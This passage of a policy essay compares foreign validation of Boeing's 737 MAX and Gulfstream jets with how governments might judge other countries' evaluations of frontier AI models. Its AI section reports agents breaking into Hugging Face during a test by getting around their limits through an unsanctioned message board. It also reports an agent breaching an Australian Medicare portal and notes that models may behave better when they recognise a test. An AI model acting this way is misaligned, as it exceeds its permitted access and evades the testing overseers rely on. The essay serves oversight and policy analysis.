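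These four items seem nearly complete. In June 2026 Florian Guillermet, Ky's successor at EASA, told a safety conference that the agency was making "very good progress on the final closure of the last actions". Shepardson reported in *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* that the remaining work was mostly processing a large volume of documents.

The promise to study the alerting system is much weaker. EASA said in November 2020 that the study was aimed at "potentially upgrading" the alerts to a more modern design, so Boeing could complete it without changing them. Ky told the European Parliament that the alerting system needed to improve, but he wanted to proceed step by step because changes could create new risks. That concern is fair where pilots move between old and new 737s.

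In March 2022 an independent report for the FAA sharply criticised the agency's decision to exempt earlier MAX models from the latest alerting standard, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022). In January 2024 a member of the European Parliament (2024) asked when EASA would require a modern alerting system on every MAX. There is little public sign that EASA has done so, and section 501 ended the American legal requirement for one on the last two models. The angle-of-attack promise fared better, probably because it specified the system, the first model to receive it and the aircraft to follow.

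Lightning protection was also still a problem two years after the MAX returned to service. In 2023 Boeing received an exemption from lightning and radiation rules for a computer on the 737-7, FlightGlobal reported. The exemption does not show that Boeing broke its agreement with EASA, which had set no deadline for the work.

### Whether Europe and Canada have approved the new models

In December 2025, EASA (2025) listed three MAX models on its type certificate: the 737-8, the 737-9 and the 737-8200, a high-density version of the 737-8. It had not validated the 737-7 or the 737-10, and the FAA had not yet certified either model.

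The FAA's deputy head, Chris Rocheleau, predicted in June 2026 that EASA would approve both models at the same time as the FAA or very soon afterwards. That has not happened for the 737-10. Six weeks after the FAA certified it, EASA and Transport Canada were still in the final stages of validating it, according to *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026). Transport Canada had recently been making test flights near Seattle and expected to finish validation in early 2027 if Boeing met all the Canadian requirements. EASA will probably finish later. The status of EASA's validation of the 737-7 is less clear.

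Canada's decision matters more than usual because the first customer for the 737-10 is the Canadian airline WestJet. In 2017 Transport Canada approved the first MAX with two concern papers still open so that it would not delay deliveries. If it again finds something it does not understand, it will face similar pressure, because a delay would hold up the first delivery of a new model. Its spokesperson has at least avoided committing to a firm date.

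### How far EASA now relies on the FAA

Ky told the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA had been steadily reducing its involvement in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend", he said, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. EASA would do more independent reviews, make its own safety assessments and pay more attention to human factors. It would apply the same policy to aircraft from Canada and Brazil, which was sensible because manufacturers there could also misjudge a function and fail to mention it.

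After the two crashes, EASA could justify examining almost any automatic flight-control function on a Boeing aircraft under the existing procedures, so it did not need a new treaty to become more involved.

The long-term policy has changed less than Ky suggested. Under the strategy they revised in 2024, the FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and ANAC still aim to reduce the technical work they do on each other's products. Relations between EASA and the FAA deteriorated after the crashes, but by June 2026 both Rocheleau and Guillermet were describing them as much better. The two agencies were also working on an agreement to share data for certification and risk management. The agreement would address part of what went wrong with MCAS if it gives EASA earlier access to safety analyses, but it could encourage EASA to rely on the FAA as it did before the crashes if the data consist mainly of conclusions.

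### What the FAA changed

A foreign regulator has more reason to rely on the FAA if the FAA now does more of the work itself. The 2020 law added requirements for safety assessments and human-factors evaluations, and made the FAA more involved in system safety assessments. When it certified the 737-7, the FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. The FAA had known too little about MCAS in some of these areas.

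"Direct review" could mean repeating an analysis or reading Boeing's summary of it. EASA would need to know which happened for each important function.

The FAA has also returned some delegated work to Boeing. The agency says it stopped Boeing employees from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, and has since let them resume. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years. An airworthiness certificate is the last step in production, so a foreign regulator can learn little from the resumption about who checks a new design. But it does show that delegation is still a normal part of the American system after the crashes.

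The 737-10 is the first airliner the FAA has certified under the full 2020 law. It underwent nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 hours of flying, but it has no service record. A long certification programme is not enough to show that the reforms work, because the original MAX had one too. Foreign regulators cannot yet judge the reforms by their results, so they will have to look at the quality of the certification work.

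One way for EASA to decide how far to rely on the FAA again is to recheck a random sample of the FAA's findings. If EASA rechecked 59 and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole set were wrong. That would be useful evidence that the poor practice EASA found in Boeing's assessments had not persisted. But up to about 50 findings in 1,000 could still be wrong, so EASA would also need to examine for itself the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

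Foreign regulators can also get information from outsiders, without going through the manufacturer or the FAA. Ed Pierson, a former production supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, alleged in January 2021 that the MAX might still have defective sensors and electrical problems. Ky said EASA was looking at Pierson's comments. An allegation like this is weak evidence until someone checks it.

### The 777X, and the cost of closer review

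Boeing's next large project is the 777X, a new version of its long-haul 777. Germany's Lufthansa is due to be an early operator, so EASA's approval will matter from the start. In June 2026 the FAA let the first model, the 777-9, enter another important phase of certification. At the time, Boeing planned to begin deliveries to Lufthansa in 2027, seven years late, according to aero.de's *Boeing: 777X-Zulassung in entscheidender Phase* (2026) ("777X certification in decisive phase").

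Recent evidence suggests that something other than tougher regulators is delaying the 777X. In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced a further delay because the aircraft's General Electric engines still lacked certification, according to airliners.de's *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* ("Boeing reports new delays to the 777X"). In November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. Neither article shows whether EASA is examining the 777X as closely as Ky promised, and EASA has published little about what it has asked Boeing to change.

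The 737-10 offers slightly better evidence about certification time. Boeing introduced it in 2017, and the FAA approved it more than nine years later, whereas the first MAX took less than five years from application to certificate. Associated Press' *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (2026) attributes the delays to technical and regulatory hurdles. These included the anti-ice system, which could overheat in rare conditions, and a late software question about missed approaches, which the FAA decided was not a safety concern. The new American law and closer FAA scrutiny also took time, so foreign reviews are only one of several possible causes of the delay.

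The wait after the FAA's approval is easier to measure. EASA approved the 737-8 in the same month as the FAA, and Canada followed about three months later. EASA approved the 737-9 in 2018, eight months after the FAA and before it had decided to examine American designs more closely. If Canada approves the 737-10 in early 2027, its wait will be roughly three to five months. By this measure, the new scrutiny has not clearly slowed validation.

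But this measure excludes any foreign work done before the FAA's decision. Rocheleau said in June that the FAA was making sure of "a comfort level between our two authorities", which suggests that it was consulting EASA before issuing its own certificate. Such consultation could lengthen the American process and shorten the wait afterwards. This is probably better, because a foreign objection is cheaper to resolve before Boeing has started building aircraft for delivery.

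There seems to be no public figure for the cost of the additional foreign review. Boeing has to pay for the retrofit, but that is the cost of improving the aircraft, and Boeing would have to pay much of it even if EASA had reviewed nothing else.

### The Gulfstream dispute

In early 2026 the US government pressed Canada to approve several business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company that had been waiting years for Canada to validate them. On 29 January President Donald Trump said that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally" refused to certify the jets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). He threatened to decertify Canadian-built aircraft and charge a 50% tariff on them unless Canada corrected this, and he singled out Bombardier, Gulfstream's Canadian rival.

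By 20 February Transport Canada had approved two older models, the G500 and G600. On 23 February, 25 days after the threat, it approved the G700 and G800. The FAA had certified these two only on the condition that Gulfstream prove by the end of 2026 that they worked properly when ice might form in the fuel system, according to Newsday (2026).

The American complaint was that Canada was taking too long to approve aircraft the FAA had already approved. The complaint has some merit, since both countries have committed to avoiding duplicated work under the US-Canada procedures. Canada may also have had a commercial motive for delay, because Gulfstream competes directly with Canada's Bombardier, but that is not evidence that Transport Canada delayed approval for that reason.

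The word "illegally" is harder to defend. Lampert and Shepardson (2026) pointed out in *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat* that a validating country has the right to refuse or ask for more data. An unresolved question about ice in the fuel system is a plausible reason to ask for more, particularly when the FAA also wants further proof.

Marie-Justine Torres, a spokeswoman for Canada's transport minister, confirmed that Transport Canada had certified the G700 and G800, but Newsday's report included no Canadian explanation of the timing.

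The order of events is well established, but it does not prove that the threat caused the approvals. Transport Canada may have been close to finishing anyway. In early February the head of the FAA said he expected Canada to approve some of the jets soon. That could mean the technical work was nearly complete or that the two governments had reached an understanding.

The timing still suggests that the threat may have had an effect. If the last approvals had been equally likely to come on any day in the following two years, the chance of their coming within 25 days would have been only about 3%. That assumption is too simple, since a review is more likely to end when the work is nearly done. Even so, four approvals in such a short period, after years of delay, are easier to explain if the threat at least made them a higher priority. Transport Canada could have sped them up without any engineer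 changing a finding, for example by moving staff from other projects.

It would be more worrying if Transport Canada had dropped a question it still considered important. It may have done this with fuel icing, but the fact that the issue is still open does not prove it. A regulator can reasonably approve an aircraft with a question outstanding if operating limits keep the risk low in the meantime. EASA did this with the MAX by banning certain precision approaches. After the MAX inquiry, however, Canadian MPs recommended withholding approval until Transport Canada had fully addressed all significant concerns. Transport Canada could meet that standard by explaining why fuel icing was not a significant concern or how it had addressed the issue.

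John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented. The threat alone may do some harm, because countries with few specialists rely partly on Transport Canada's willingness to disagree with the FAA. New Zealand, for example, took the Canadian directive as evidence that the MAX was safe. If these countries suspect that Canada approves American aircraft to avoid tariffs, its agreement with the FAA will reassure them less, even when Canadian engineers have done careful work. Transport Canada could reduce that suspicion by publishing the technical reasons for its approval and any conditions attached.

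## Deciding whether to accept another country's AI evaluations

A government whose public agencies and companies use advanced AI models from abroad must similarly decide whether to accept the safety tests done in the developer's country, check some of them, or repeat them. Many of the most capable models, often called frontier models, come from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These models have no internationally recognised equivalent of a type certificate, so a foreign government has to gather what evidence it can from several sources.

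### What comes with a foreign model

Developers test their own models and summarise the results in a document called a system card. They also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes groups that run their own tests, groups that review the company's methods, and experts who try the model on tasks from their field. Some testers received early versions of GPT-5 with fewer safeguards, which showed more clearly what the model could do. But they had to sign non-disclosure agreements and get OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI's contracts also treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

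The terms improved in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ["Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"], 2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

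A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors with narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six worked inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether the company's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire is to study how models work internally.

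*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

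These rights clearly improve on a contract that required written approval for everything. However, safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

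A foreign government may receive a credible conclusion with little of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

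British MPs then asked for the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something is not a reason for not sharing it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

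Byrne's argument is strong, because regulators routinely see trade secrets. Boeing, for example, showed EASA hundreds of documents that it did not publish. Anthropic has a better case for being careful about who receives the material, since a parliamentary committee may have less experience than a technical regulator in protecting such information. Showing the material to a few cleared specialists would address most of that concern.

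The same METR assessment suggests what a government can miss by reading only public documents. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's private report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. EASA had a similar complaint about how Boeing and the FAA had presented MCAS.

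### What a receiving state can do itself

The European Union has the most explicit legal powers. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement"), lists the articles now in force:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
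- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate risks on a large scale. It can appoint independent experts to do this. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

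On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

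Regulators may be limited more by staff than by law. The EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). About 20 EASA experts took 20 months to examine one aircraft, the MAX, whereas the EU's unit has to keep up with every major AI developer.

Britain has more experience of testing but less power to require it. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the cooperation of their developers. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. In December a minister said, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute continued to test the world's most capable models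 before deployment. Both statements can be true if the institute tests most leading models, but Britain evidently cannot count on testing all of them.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also worked with developers by agreement. It does not appear to have anything like the FAA's role. Companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The MP whose question prompted the December answer described a US power to halt AI development on safety grounds as still a proposal.

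Institutes can also test together, as the American and British institutes did in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards. A wider network of institutes has run joint exercises on openly available models, partly to see how differences in method affect results. Joint testing resembles the Certification Management Team more than a shared regulator, because each government still has to decide what to do with the findings.

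### How far the comparison with aviation holds

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) uses aviation as one of its precedents for regulating AI across borders. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not individual companies or AI models. To be certified, a country would need rules and oversight that met an international standard. Other countries would enforce the standard by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

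This proposal would help a small state by letting it check one certificate instead of hundreds of models. But the United States would have passed almost any reasonable test of its aviation oversight in 2017, when the FAA certified the MAX. A certificate for a country's oversight system is weak evidence that its regulators have not missed a fault in a particular product. Importing countries would also have to be willing to refuse American AI if the United States did not join, and they would lose a great deal by doing so.

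The table compares what a foreign authority had to work with when it reviewed the MAX with what a government has for AI today.

| | Aircraft | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | An international minimum and detailed national codes | None for what embedded evaluators can see or how they report; Britain plans to publish proposals for technical standards |
| Home regulator | The FAA has to find that a design complies before issuing a certificate | Mostly pledges by companies in the US |
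| Notice of new features | The manufacturer has to describe them when it seeks validation | The EU can demand information; most other countries depend on the developer |
| Access to the product | The regulator's pilots can fly it | Any government can try a released model, but needs consent or legal powers to see training records and unreleased versions |
| Power to stop use | Grounding orders and airspace bans | The EU can restrict or recall a model; powers elsewhere vary |
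| Speed of change | Design changes need approval | Developers can often change a model or its safeguards without approval |

The last row shows why a long review is much less useful for AI. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every four months. If a government reviewed one model for as long as EASA reviewed the MAX, the developer would have released five newer versions by the end. The government would either approve an obsolete model or assume that its findings still applied to the new one. It would do better to test a few important things quickly and repeat those tests on each version.

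A national ban also protects a country less from AI than from aircraft. When China grounded the MAX, its airlines' passengers were immediately safer because they no longer flew on it. But an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can run in one country and damage systems in another that never approved it. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A ban on selling the model abroad would not have prevented the break-in.

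AI tests are also harder to interpret than aircraft tests, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing the finished model is not enough. Apollo also points out that some of the worst risks could arise inside the AI company before release, and that others depend on how the company monitors its models. Apollo believes tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

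AI is easier to check in one respect, because a computer can give an AI agent 300,000 tasks, while a regulator could never watch even 30,000 crews handle an emergency. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of that size has about a 95% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once. At an assumed $1 per task, the trial would cost $300,000. The result is reliable only if the agent behaves the same way on test tasks as on real ones, so testers should make the tasks realistic and, where possible, examine the agent's reasoning.

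If a model's weights (the numbers set during training) are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model. A foreign government can therefore test it as thoroughly as it likes without asking the developer, but nobody can recall all the copies.

### The case for relying on other countries' evaluations

Few people understand how models learn and how tests can mislead well enough to evaluate AI, and developers want to hire the same people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A small ministry that recruits three capable evaluators may learn more by having them read other countries' reports critically than by having them run a weaker version of the same tests.

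Good evaluation is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, which a mid-sized country could hardly match.

Security is a good reason not to give governments copies of a model's weights. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. If 30 governments each held a copy, and each had a 1% chance per year of having it stolen, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one theft in a year. Governments can do most tests without a copy, either over a connection to the developer's computers or by sending staff to the developer's premises.

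A country that delayed an important American AI model might also face retaliation. The US threatened Canada with tariffs and decertification over its slow approval of Gulfstream's jets, and many countries would have less to bargain with than the EU. This risk is a practical reason to act with other countries, but it isn't evidence about whether a model is safe.

### The case for checking for oneself

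Outside evaluators are more independent than the developers' own employees, but they still depend on the companies. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

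Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research, and METR's openness about the redactions counts somewhat against the charge. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end its arrangement with an embedded evaluator, whereas Boeing could not revoke the FAA's authority and the FAA could stop Boeing employees from making findings on its behalf.

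Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A foreign government can reasonably use these evaluators' reports as evidence, but it should not treat them as a regulator's findings.

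A government may also care about things that a developer or an American evaluator has little reason to examine. Safeguards that work in English may be weaker in Icelandic or Khmer, and an evaluator in California will not know how an agent behaves with another country's tax software. Brazil noticed MCAS by making its own list of differences. A ministry might make a similar discovery by listing everything a new version of an AI system can do that the old one could not.

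Late notice of incidents is the most concrete problem so far. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The direct effects seem to have been minor, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By contrast, the FAA issued a warning within nine days of the Lion Air crash.

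Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, made a similar complaint about Hugging Face. He said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported. In Britain, the chair of another parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

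Testing a model more thoroughly before release does not solve this problem. A government also needs to legally require developers to report incidents, and to monitor its own systems so that it can detect an intruder even if the developer says nothing. If it hears about a breach within days, it can look for the same weakness in its other systems before another agent finds it.

### A worked case

Suppose that a hypothetical country of ten million people, outside the EU, is considering an American AI agent for its public hospitals. The agent would book appointments and update patient records. The health ministry has the developer's system card, an outside evaluator's report with redactions, and a short summary of tests by the British institute. It could adapt EASA's four conditions for the MAX into these questions:

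1. Which findings must the ministry make for itself? EASA made its own findings on everything Boeing changed. The ministry cannot do that for a whole model, but it can test the protections it would depend on most: whether the agent opens only the records it is allowed to see, stops when told to, and refuses dangerous requests in the national language.
2. Where else could the same kind of mistake exist? In the Hugging Face incident, agents got around their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The ministry should ask which of the developer's other safety results assume that agents cannot communicate.
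3. Does the ministry understand past incidents well enough? It needs to know what caused them, whether the hospital agent uses the same software, and how long the developer took to tell those affected.
4. Are the hospital staff ready? They have to be able to recognise a wrong change to a record, reverse it, and book appointments by hand if the agent is switched off.

The ministry has four ways to answer them. The costs below exclude computing and are based on each expert costing $300,000 a year and the developer releasing three versions a year.

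| Option | Work involved | Cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Two people read the reports | $0.6 million | The ministry inherits whatever the evaluators missed or had to remove |
| Sample re-testing | Ten people spend six weeks on each version | $1 million | It cannot show what happened in training |
| Pooled review | Six countries share an institute with 60 staff | $3 million | The members have to agree on priorities |
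| Full review | The country employs the 60 staff itself | $18 million | The developer may refuse the access that would make it worthwhile |

The ministry could reasonably accept the other country's evaluation of a tool that drafts letters for officials to check. That evaluation would not be enough for an agent that can alter medical records, because the evaluators did not test the hospitals' systems and the ministry cannot see all the evidence for their conclusions.

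Sample re-testing would fill part of that gap quickly. Suppose the developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the ministry sends the model 300 such requests in the national language. If the reported rate holds, the model should answer about three. The chance of it answering eight or more would be only about 1%, so that result would be good evidence that the safeguards are weaker in that language. The ministry could then show the developer the results and ask for a correction.

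The ministry still would not know whether the model had learned during training to hide bad behaviour, or how well the developer monitors it. Finding out would require inside access, which a country of this size probably could not get alone. Six countries together would be more important customers, and a developer would have to accommodate only one team instead of six. A joint institute could also ask to see redacted evidence in confidence, as Byrne did. But it would take perhaps two years to set up, and the hospitals want the agent now.

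The best choice is probably to re-test a sample of this agent's safeguards and start building a pooled institute to review later agents. A full national review would cost six times as much as a share in the institute and would still depend on the same company for evidence.

Suppose the ministry's tests go well, but the developer has not explained whether the hospital agent shares software with one involved in an earlier breach. The ministry could let the agent book appointments but keep it out of patient records until the developer answers. EASA did something similar when it let the MAX fly but banned certain precision approaches. If shared software does turn out to make the agent dangerous, it will not have had access to patient records.

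A country without the EU's legal powers can put many of its conditions in the purchase contract. This country could require 30 days' notice before the developer changes the model, a report within 72 hours of any incident involving the same software, and a right to suspend the agent without penalty. It might not get all of these, and a developer may insist on installing an urgent security fix immediately. But reporting incidents is little burden for an honest company, and a refusal to promise it would be a good reason to buy from someone else.

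The contract would not protect the country from agents it never bought. The country needs the same defences against those agents as against human hackers, and an agreement that the American government or the developers will warn it promptly when one of their agents gets into its systems.
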